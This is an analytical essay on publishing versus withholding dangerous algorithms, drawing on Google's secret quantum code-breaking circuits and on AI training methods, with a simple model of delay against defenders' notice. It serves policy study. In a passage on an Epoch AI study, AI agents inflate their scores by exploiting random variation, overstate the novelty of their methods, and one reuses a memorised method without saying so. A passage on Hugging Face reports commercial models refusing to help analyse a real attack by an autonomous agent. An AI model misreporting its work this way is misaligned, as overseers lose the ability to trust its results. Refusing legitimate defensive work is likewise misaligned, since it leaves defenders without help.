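In about June 2025, Gidney found a way to attack elliptic-curve cryptography with a tenth of the computing resources previously needed. He intended to publish it, as he had with similar results, but this time people objected. If quantum computers arrived soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and the details could then help attackers more than defenders.

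As a compromise, Google published estimates of the computing resources needed to run its code-breaking circuits, but not the circuits themselves, which are lists of quantum operations. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the decision on 31 March in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. They said Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

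Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders need accurate estimates, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their cryptography. Defenders do not need the circuits, which might help an attacker. Security researchers often give a software company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and longer when the flaw is hard to fix. Google considered elliptic-curve cryptography hard to fix. It also worried that an unsupported claim could do harm, since the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence.

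Google supported its figures with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Its researchers wrote a program that ran a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. The circuit performed one step of the attack, which accounts for most of the computation the attack requires. An ordinary computer can simulate this step, so the researchers could test it without a quantum computer. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it hard for anyone to choose easy ones. The proof was meant to convince outsiders that Google had a circuit that passed this test within the stated limits on qubits and gates.

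The reliability of Google's zero-knowledge proof depended on the checking program, which had bugs. On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof for a circuit that appeared to beat both of Google's. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that one bug let the circuit perform Toffoli gates without adding to the count, and another let it erase information in a way that no quantum computer could. The forged proof passed Google's original verification. It reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the underlying circuit used almost six million.

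Babbush and colleagues had issued a corrected version of their paper and software two days earlier. The forgery showed that somebody could have faked the original proof, not that Google had, so it did not undermine their resource estimates. Trail of Bits found the bugs because Google had published the checking program. The company points out that a proof of this kind still requires trust, but in the people who write and check the software rather than in quantum experts. It also argues that such proofs can't replace eventual publication, since some defenders rely on the technical details.

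On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to 10% fewer gates. He also released his code, following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible. He did not address Google's arguments for secrecy in his paper. The consultant Marin Ivezic, in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), considers the publication useful to defenders, who can now check the figures themselves.

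Others soon improved on these results. Long and colleagues describe an open contest in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents worked on the same step of the attack. One of the organisers, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, also co-wrote Google's paper. By 26 July, the best entry's score (qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates) was more than 50% lower than Google's. This comparison is approximate because the contest set a slightly easier task and counted resources differently. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes another open design, with 49 fewer qubits and about 45% less counted work than the upper limits for Google's low-gate circuit. The actual requirements of Google's circuit could be lower than those limits.

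### Gidney's case against withholding

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day the paper appeared and concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". He had not expected the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits for different purposes share parts such as adders and multipliers, so keeping one method secret may require keeping related ones secret too. In late 2025, a Google paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm had explained how to multiply with fewer qubits. Schrottenloher read Google's earlier papers and worked out how the same ideas applied to elliptic curves.

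Announcing that a result is being kept secret also attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could increase the number of people working on one of its problems a hundredfold. He mentions a public challenge that was being set up as a direct result of Google's paper.

Just knowing that a solution exists can help people find it. Gidney compares this to the story of George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Other researchers learned from Google's proof that a better circuit was possible and roughly how good it could be. They also learned who had the circuit. Gidney warns that if code-breaking machines already existed, publishing such a proof would show criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten.

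The timing is consistent with Gidney's argument but doesn't prove it. Nobody else published equivalent circuits in the roughly ten months when Google kept quiet, and somebody did within about two months of the announcement. But the multiplication paper had been public for only part of those ten months, so the announcement may not be the only reason the circuits appeared when they did. Someone could also have found them earlier and kept them secret.

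Withholding the circuits for two months did not directly prevent any attacks, because no machine could have run them. Schrottenloher published in June 2026, and EconoTimes reported in October that nobody had yet built a quantum computer capable of breaking this cryptography. At most, secrecy briefly delayed other people's improvements. A two-month delay could matter much more if suitable machines already existed and defenders were close to finishing the switch.

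### How far the comparison with AI holds

Shor's algorithm threatens particular cryptographic systems, and an organisation can list the products that use them. A better way of training language models might help with translation, programming and fraud at once, so its developers can't produce a similar list or easily separate the harmful uses from the rest. A method designed to find one kind of software flaw would be closer to Shor's algorithm, but most AI methods are far more general.

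The defence is also much clearer in cryptography than in AI. Organisations can install replacement algorithms before a quantum computer capable of running Shor's attack exists, and an algorithm that resists the attack also protects against every later improvement to it. AI developers and users have only a partial equivalent. If they expect better models to be good at hacking, they can repair software and strengthen networks in advance. They can't prepare for loss of control in the same way, because nobody has a proven way to control a system much more capable than today's.

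Even in cryptography, the defence doesn't protect everything. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable to a quantum attack. Some of their owners have lost their private keys and can't move the coins to a safer system. Old devices that nobody can update pose a similar problem. An AI defence that every user had to install would probably also leave some people unprotected.

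Researchers can estimate the machine needed for Shor's attack because they know exactly what counts as success and how many operations it takes. Even so, those estimates have changed 20-fold in a few years. A scaling law may predict how well a larger AI model will guess the next word, but not how much compute it would need to break into a well-defended network. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't solve this problem, because although it could show that a secret training method had beaten an older one in a small experiment, it couldn't show how large the advantage would be at an untested scale.

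Gidney's objections to secrecy carry over to AI more easily than the defences do. AI methods also share components, and a company that announces a breakthrough tells its rivals where to look. But circuit designers could easily test each new idea and see at once whether it matched Google's figures. AI researchers often can't test ideas this easily. Someone who reinvented a scale-dependent training method might see no benefit in a small experiment and give up on it, so that kind of secret could last longer than Google's did.

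## How long does a withheld algorithm stay unknown?

Outside researchers matched Google's secret quantum circuits about two months after hearing of them, but other algorithms have stayed secret for more than a decade. Secrecy reduces the danger only if the algorithm is still secret when enough compute arrives to make it dangerous.

### Secrets with known dates

Cryptography has the best records, because agencies and companies eventually admitted what they had known. AI has a few recent cases.

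| Method | Who had it first | How it became public | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | British intelligence, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| The RSA system | British intelligence, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
| Public key exchange | British intelligence, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the US National Security Agency, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 |
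| RC4, a commercial cipher | RSA Data Security, 1987 | Anonymous posting, 1994 | 7 |
| A5/1, a cipher for mobile calls | The phone industry, 1987 | Researchers took it from a phone, 1999 | 12 |
| Training models to reason at length | OpenAI, announced September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 0.4 |
| Training models to write olympiad-level proofs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced July 2025 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | 0.4 |

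The British discoveries were made at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, where James Ellis showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle but could not find a practical way to do it. Three years later a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, who solved it in an evening. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found the same solution within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper, which had set out the problem publicly. In both cases, the answer came quickly once capable people knew what to look for. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

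Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer, even though evidence of it had been published. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences carry through to the encrypted versions. IBM's engineers knew about the technique when they designed the Data Encryption Standard, and they chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. The US government published those tables in the 1970s. Academics studied them for years, and some suspected a hidden weakness, but no outsider worked out which attack the tables were designed to resist until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it.

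OpenAI withheld the recipe for its reasoning models and hid their raw reasoning from users, but it disclosed the general approach. In September 2024 it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the models to think at length before answering, and it showed that performance rose with more compute both in training and at run time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and published a working recipe in January 2025. DeepSeek had a head start, since in February 2024 it had published one of the main ingredients, a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's models.

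In a similar case, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but did not publish how they had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of about the same standard along with its training method, which may differ from the ones the other two companies used.

Both AI gaps are counted from an announcement because outsiders don't know when the developers found their methods. Press reports described an OpenAI project on reasoning as early as November 2023, so the company may have had the basic idea for more than a year before DeepSeek published. The gaps are short partly because AI has far more researchers than academic cryptography had in the 1970s, and partly because those researchers knew from the announcements that the goal was within reach.

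The table can't show how long a secret typically lasts, because it leaves out secrets that are still kept. If GCHQ made another discovery in 1975 that no academic has matched, that gap is already over 50 years and nobody outside the agency can count it. Very short gaps are probably missing too, since a company has little reason to mention a secret that a rival published three months later.

METR's assessment of Anthropic confirms that any such list omits some AI secrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has unpublished information about its methods, but not whether any rival already has the same methods.

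### How methods get out

Independent discovery is the only route to a withheld algorithm that the developer can't block, because it needs no contact with the developer. The other routes pass through the developer's own staff, computers or products.

Staff who change jobs take what they know with them. Most leading American AI companies are in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta hired at least ten researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic within a few weeks. A departing researcher may not legally copy files or pass on trade secrets, but can hardly forget which approaches failed. That knowledge could save a new employer more compute than knowing the method that worked.

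A leak can reveal a withheld algorithm much sooner than rediscovery would. RC4's code was only a few dozen lines long, and after someone posted it to a mailing list in 1994, anyone could use it.

A stolen method is still unknown to most people. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files over about a year. The files mostly concerned AI chips and the software that runs Google's data centres, not training methods, but someone with similar access could have copied training methods too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of algorithmic secrets, and what governments could do to encourage it, among the questions that still need research.

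Products reveal their methods to different degrees. Engineers could extract A5/1 because every phone contained it. A company that lets people use a model only over the internet doesn't expose its training method this way, but customers can still learn what the model does, how long it takes and roughly what it costs to run. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers, which may give those models a similar ability without the original method.

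Different groups could learn a withheld algorithm in different ways and at different times. A hostile state might steal it after one year, a rival company might discover it independently after two, and a criminal group might have to wait until somebody published it. Secrecy could therefore delay the state by only a year and still keep the algorithm from the criminals for a decade.

### What discovery costs

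Independent discovery takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute used to train the models in its experiments, and he recorded the speed of the hardware.

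The last column below converts some of his figures into running time on one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption.

| Innovation | Compute in the published experiments | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 11 hours |
| Rotary encoding, 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 27 hours |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute, 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 years |
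| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 years |
| Predicting several pieces of text at once, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 years |

The last of these used the most compute of any in the catalogue, but still about 1,300 times less than the largest known training run. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He estimates a similar share for researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries.

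Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Most of these were ways of spreading the same calculation over many chips, so their inventors already knew that the trained model would come out the same. Testing them still took a lot of hardware. One 2021 method was briefly tested on the equivalent of about 480 chips of the kind used in the table.

The experiments are becoming more expensive. Barnett found that the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding experiments that used negligible compute. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

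Someone rediscovering an algorithm could need more or less compute than these figures suggest. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later researchers often used much more compute to check that a method worked in large models. Barnett also had no data on private methods or on training after the first stage, where reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of compute. But the original researchers had little reason to save compute, and someone with fewer chips could run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

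### Does rediscovery come with the compute?

The resources needed for discovery are relevant to an argument that secrecy makes little difference for latent hazards in particular. A method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive until somebody tries it with a lot of compute, so the first people able to notice its value are those who nearly have enough compute to use it. Once several developers have reached that point, any of them might find it. Rediscovery would then come at about the time the method became dangerous, and publishing it earlier would add little danger.

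Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from growing compute budgets. If so, developers with similar budgets should recognize the value of the same methods at similar times.

Around 1805 Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote down a fast way to break a signal into its component frequencies, but he never published it. Nobody was hiding the method, and several people found versions of it over the next 150 years, but it became widely known only after 1965, when James Cooley and John Tukey published what is now called the fast Fourier transform. Scientists and engineers took it up almost at once because they now had electronic computers to run it on.

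The argument depends on how the compute needed to find a method compares with the compute needed to make it dangerous. Barnett's catalogue suggests that finding a method usually takes much less. If dangerous use takes 1,000 times as much compute as discovery, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year will have enough for the experiments about four years before it has enough for the dangerous training run. Other people would then have about four years to find the method while it was still harmless, and secrecy would help only if they all failed.

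Finding an algorithm can also take more compute than using it. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to compare recipes for reinforcement learning, while their longest single run took 100,000. A reader of their paper can skip the search and use the best recipe. Compute is growing fivefold a year, so a fourfold saving equals about ten months of growth. The saving would matter much more to a reader with a fixed compute budget, who might never have been able to run the search.

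The argument is weakest where it assumes that laboratories able to afford a discovery will make it. The transformer's experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips, so many laboratories could have paid for them in 2017, but only one team had the idea. Nobody knows how long the others would have taken, because Google published it. Academics took 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, even though they faced no comparable shortage of computing power. Several people, however, invented backpropagation long before they had suitable hardware.

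Scale-dependent methods do not always need large experiments. Of the two best measured examples, the transformer beat its rivals from the start, while the Chinchilla rule's benefit hardly showed in small experiments. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer experiments.

Even if someone soon rediscovers a withheld algorithm, it might not reach everyone. A rival company that finds it may also keep it secret. A small group may be able to rent enough chips to use it years later but have no researchers who could find it. The argument that others will rediscover the algorithm anyway is therefore strongest for large developers and states, which have both the compute and the staff, and weaker for smaller actors, who mostly depend on what others publish or leak.

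### Can AI models reinvent a method?

AI agents might eventually supply the ideas and skill that such groups lack. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the model had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a finished language model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

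Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. Each had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for training time and excluding gains due to chance, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier work it had access to. Fable 5 produced no meaningful improvement.

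Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation, although transcripts show that they recognised this effect. Their reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Anyone using such agents to look for a rival's secret would have to check each supposed discovery, which takes some of the expertise that the agents were meant to replace.

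While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it, got several poor results and stopped. Owen and Bye report that models failed to match the original result even when they had memorised the method or were given the paper. These trials can't show whether the newer models could have invented the method, but they show that a model can have a description of a method and still fail to make it work. For now, this reduces what a group relying mostly on AI agents could gain from a published paper.

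The test covered one method and only two models that had not seen it. The agents also had no hint that anyone had succeeded, whereas DeepSeek had one from OpenAI's announcement. A different experiment suggests that AI models are becoming more inventive. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mainly adjusted settings, such as the number of training passes over the images, while the newer model, Fable, introduced new ideas.

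### Is faster AI research shortening secrecy?

AI could also shorten the time an algorithm stays secret by speeding up human researchers, even if it invents nothing on its own. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, found no clear sign of such a speedup in public records. It tracked improvements on seven problems, including training a small language model, compressing text, playing chess and multiplying matrices, and found that the pace of optimisation had not clearly increased. Solutions to a well-known list of open mathematical problems did seem to be coming faster, but METR found it hard to establish how fast they had come before.

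Three months later, METR found a larger effect inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

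METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Bot Mutiny also reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. That fits Epoch AI's result that the models are useful assistants but poor at inventing things on their own.

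*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further in the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A doubling of overall progress implies a larger increase in the rate at which Anthropic finds better methods. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each had contributed half and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives her own estimate as two to three times.

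She then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute contribute equally to finding methods, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. With compute unchanged, finding methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are found first. The model is very simple, but its result is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

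If rivals made similar gains, a secret that would have lasted four years might last only 16 months to two years, though METR did not measure this. How soon others rediscover a method depends on how fast they do research. If Anthropic alone researched twice as fast, it would accumulate secrets more quickly, but others would not rediscover them any sooner.

Rivals also need compute for their experiments. In Cotra's model, a group with the same AI assistance as a leading developer but a hundredth of its experimental compute would find new methods a tenth as fast. AI assistance would therefore do the most to shorten how long the largest developers can keep methods secret from one another. Smaller groups might still find the many methods that take little compute to test, but they would have to wait for the rest to be leaked or published.

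## Is it safer to publish an algorithm while compute is still scarce?

Publishing a method before anyone can exploit it gives defenders time to prepare, but it may also make the danger arrive sooner. Whether early publication is safer depends mainly on whether others would have found the method before the compute arrived, who would have found it, and whether defenders would use the extra time.

### The case for publishing early

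Many defences take years to build. If a training method will let models break into well-defended networks once developers can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, network operators who read about it five years in advance can use that time to repair software and replace old equipment. They get no warning if the method stays secret until someone uses it. Shor's paper gave cryptographers this kind of early warning.

Early publication also lets researchers find a method's flaws while the systems built with it are weak. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes a similar argument for releasing models gradually, so that people can adapt and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Anyone with a modest budget can train small models with a published method and study how they fail, but some failures may appear only at large scale.

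Outsiders may be particularly good at finding safety problems. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. If outside criticism corrects this bias, openness could help safety work more than it helps the rest of AI development.

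Defenders may not need the algorithm itself. Bostrom distinguishes openness about capabilities and plans, which helps society prepare, from openness about code and technical details, which does less to help people foresee what is coming. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that telling people what existing models can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. But an algorithm that needs future compute to become dangerous has no dangerous capability to report yet. Its author could only publish a forecast, which other people would find hard to check without the method.

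### The case against

A published method attracts people who improve it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) describes how better AI systems lead to further progress by earning revenue, drawing investment and helping laboratories recruit talented researchers. A paper that only shows promise may have some of the same effect. Follow-on work can then reduce the compute the method needs, much as later papers reduced the size of the quantum computer needed for Shor's attack. If that happens, the danger arrives sooner than the author expected.

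Bostrom expects safety researchers to share most of their results whatever the rest of the field does, so greater openness may speed up safety research less than other AI research.

His main objection is that openness makes the race between developers closer. When everyone has the same algorithms, only differences in compute and data separate them. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test controls for a finished system. With a two-year lead, it can do this and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead, it would have to let a rival overtake it. Precautions that make a system slower or less capable cause the same difficulty. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely at least one will skip the precautions.

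Openness also affects which developers can win. Bostrom gives a model in which building an advanced system takes several separate ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in the time available, which gives a team of ten a 65% chance. If they need three ideas and nobody publishes, the team succeeds 28% of the time and the lone researcher 0.1%, a ratio of about 280. If others have already published two of the three, the ratio falls to 6.5. A small group with enough compute could then supply the last idea. When developers lack only compute, as with a latent hazard, openness instead favours whoever can buy the most chips.

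An author who withholds a method can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is published. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the author expects to learn something in the meantime, for instance from larger experiments. Bostrom thinks the best policy may depend on timing. If the most dangerous AI is still far off, most of what developers publish today would have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm and still brings its near-term benefits. A developer could publish freely at first and stop later. But a developer who can stop at any time hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and Bostrom considers that promise one of the main reasons for favouring openness.

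People may also fail to act on a very early warning. The US government opened its competition for replacement cryptography 22 years after Shor's paper, and a warning about an AI method would usually be much vaguer.

### Does the knowledge help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, offers a framework for comparing these effects. What attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Attackers gain most when they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For a latent hazard, there may be almost no attackers in this zone on the day of publication. More enter it later, as people who could never have invented the method become able to afford the compute.

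How much defenders gain depends on the same two conditions, and also on how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. All of these favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. A company can often write a patch in weeks and install it automatically over the internet. Defenders gain much less when the flaw is in a physical lock. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and he knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except giving up master keys. Defenders gain even less from nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

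Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Detection systems help, but attackers can use them too. When researchers ran the output of Grover, a model built to write fake news for study, through a detector, the articles that got past it were harder to detect afterwards. Defenders are also sometimes large technology companies, which gain less from publication because they could often discover the method themselves.

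They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They argue from general features of the field rather than from measurements, and they leave out the ordinary scientific and economic benefits of publishing. Their conclusion applies less to a method whose main danger is finding software flaws, since defenders can use the same method to find and patch them.

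Slow defences are more practical when the compute needed for an attack is many years away. A city couldn't replace every lock in the month after someone publishes an attack, but it could over ten years. The delay helps much less when nobody knows of an effective defence.

### A simple model of delay and notice

The earlier calculation of added danger used a known date of rediscovery, but an author has to treat that date as a matter of chance. In the following illustrative model, enough compute to make the method dangerous arrives after *T* years. If the author withholds the method, other people rediscover and publish it after *R* years. This happens at a constant rate of λ a year, so *R* is 1/λ on average.

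- If the author publishes now, the danger starts in year *T* and defenders have *T* years' notice.
- If the author withholds and *R* is less than *T*, the danger still starts in year *T*, but defenders lose *R* years of notice.
- If the author withholds and *R* is greater than *T*, the danger starts *R* − *T* years later, but defenders lose all *T* years of notice.

The chance that nobody has found the method by year *T* is e^(−λT). Because the rate is constant, the further wait from then on again averages 1/λ years. Therefore:

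average delay = e^(−λT)/λ

average notice lost = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

Lost notice and delay always add up to 1/λ, since the part of *R* before year *T* is lost notice and the part after it is delay.

| Rediscovery rate λ | Compute arrives after | Average delay | Average notice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.5 a year | 5 years | 2 months | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 a year | 10 years | 5 days | 2.0 years |
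| 0.1 a year | 1 year | 9.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.1 a year | 5 years | 6.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 3.7 years | 6.3 years |

Withholding gains more in delay than it loses in notice only when λT is below 0.69, meaning that the compute arrives before rediscovery becomes more likely than not. If λ is 0.5 per year, the compute must arrive within about 17 months; if it is 0.1, within about seven years. Known secrets have lasted from a few months to more than a decade, so either rate is plausible. For a given rate, withholding is better under this model if the compute will arrive soon, and publishing if it will arrive later.

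A year of delay may be worth more than a year of notice, because delay protects even people who have not prepared. With λ at 0.5 and *T* at 5, a year of delay would have to be worth about 11 years of notice to justify withholding the algorithm. With λ at 0.1 and the same *T*, it would have to be worth only about eight months of notice.

The rate λ depends partly on what other authors decide. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than excuse a publication because somebody else will soon publish the same result. Suppose λ is 0.5 because five other groups would each find and publish the method at a rate of 0.1 a year. With *T* at 5, an author who withholds alone delays the danger by two months. If four of the five groups also withhold, the rate falls to 0.1 and the delay rises to six years. A shared rule could therefore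 delay the danger far longer than one author's restraint, although it wouldn't stop a group from using a method it had found and kept to itself.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Rediscovery probably gets easier as compute gets cheaper, so its rate may not be constant. Suppose nobody else can find the method until the necessary experiments become affordable in year 4, and the rate is 0.5 a year after that. Rediscovery then takes six years on average. With *T* at 5, withholding the method delays the danger by 1.2 years and gives defenders 4.8 fewer years of notice. With a constant rate and the same six-year average, the delay would be 2.6 years and the lost notice 3.4 years. Secrecy is therefore less useful when rediscoveries cluster around the date when the compute arrives. If they always came exactly on that date, secrecy would deprive defenders of all five years of notice without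 delaying the danger.

Whoever rediscovers the method may keep it secret. If no rediscovery ever warned defenders, withholding at λ = 0.5 and *T* = 5 would make them lose all five years of notice instead of 1.8, and would still delay the danger by only two months. That calculation assumes the secret discoverers would do harm. If most of them are companies that would use the method carefully, harmful rediscoveries would be less frequent and withholding would delay the danger for longer. An author could also warn defenders privately, which would preserve some of the notice if they believed the warning.

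Publication may also make the danger arrive sooner. Suppose follow-on work would reduce *T* from five years to four, and a later publication by somebody else would not have the same effect. At λ = 0.5, the delay from withholding then rises from two months to 1.2 years, while the lost notice falls from 1.8 years to 0.8, which reverses the comparison. The amount of acceleration is one of the hardest quantities to estimate, because nobody can observe how a field would have developed without a particular paper.

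Finally, defenders may not act on early notice. If they ignore every warning until two years before the danger, publication gives them two useful years of notice. Withholding at λ = 0.5 and *T* = 5 still gives them 1.7 on average, because somebody else has usually published the method by then. Withholding therefore reduces their useful notice by about three months, not much more than the two months by which it delays the danger. At λ = 0.1, they lose 1.3 useful years, but the danger is delayed by six. The case for early publication is therefore much stronger where an organisation has the money and authority to start work at once.

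### Whom does withholding delay?

The model treats everyone who might misuse a method as a single actor, but secrecy may barely slow a well-funded state while keeping the method from a hospital's security team. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this problem for the release of model weights. It distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic adversaries who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations.

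If a developer withholds a model, other groups may still obtain a substitute by stealing the weights, training a model on the original's answers, or using a comparable model released by someone else. Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D. If λ_S is greater than λ_D, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders.

The same rates determine who gains most from release. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ still has none after *t* years with probability e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to that group is *q*, release has by then raised the group's expected capability by *q*·e^(−λt). With *q* = 1 and Commey's illustrative baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release makes adversaries 39 percentage points more likely to have the capability after a year, and defenders 50 points more likely.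 If adversaries find substitutes slowly (0.2) and defenders quickly (1.5), the increases are 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders.

These figures don't settle whether release is better, and Commey identifies several things that can reverse the ranking:

- **Opportunistic misuse.** People who would never have found a substitute gain almost the full capability from release.
- **Defensive reach.** Release protects more systems only if many independent defenders put the model to use.
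- **Safeguard friction.** Built-in restrictions may deter casual misuse but also slow down legitimate work.
- **Irreversible losses.** The developer can't recall copies of the weights if the release turns out badly.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If it is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, adversaries can gain more from its release even if they find substitutes much faster.

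An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. After an autonomous agent broke into some of its systems, the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to Commey, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines to study more than 17,000 recorded events. The case doesn't show how often models refuse such requests, or that releasing more weights would have prevented the attack.

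Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access before a public release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. Nobody has measured most of the model's quantities, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

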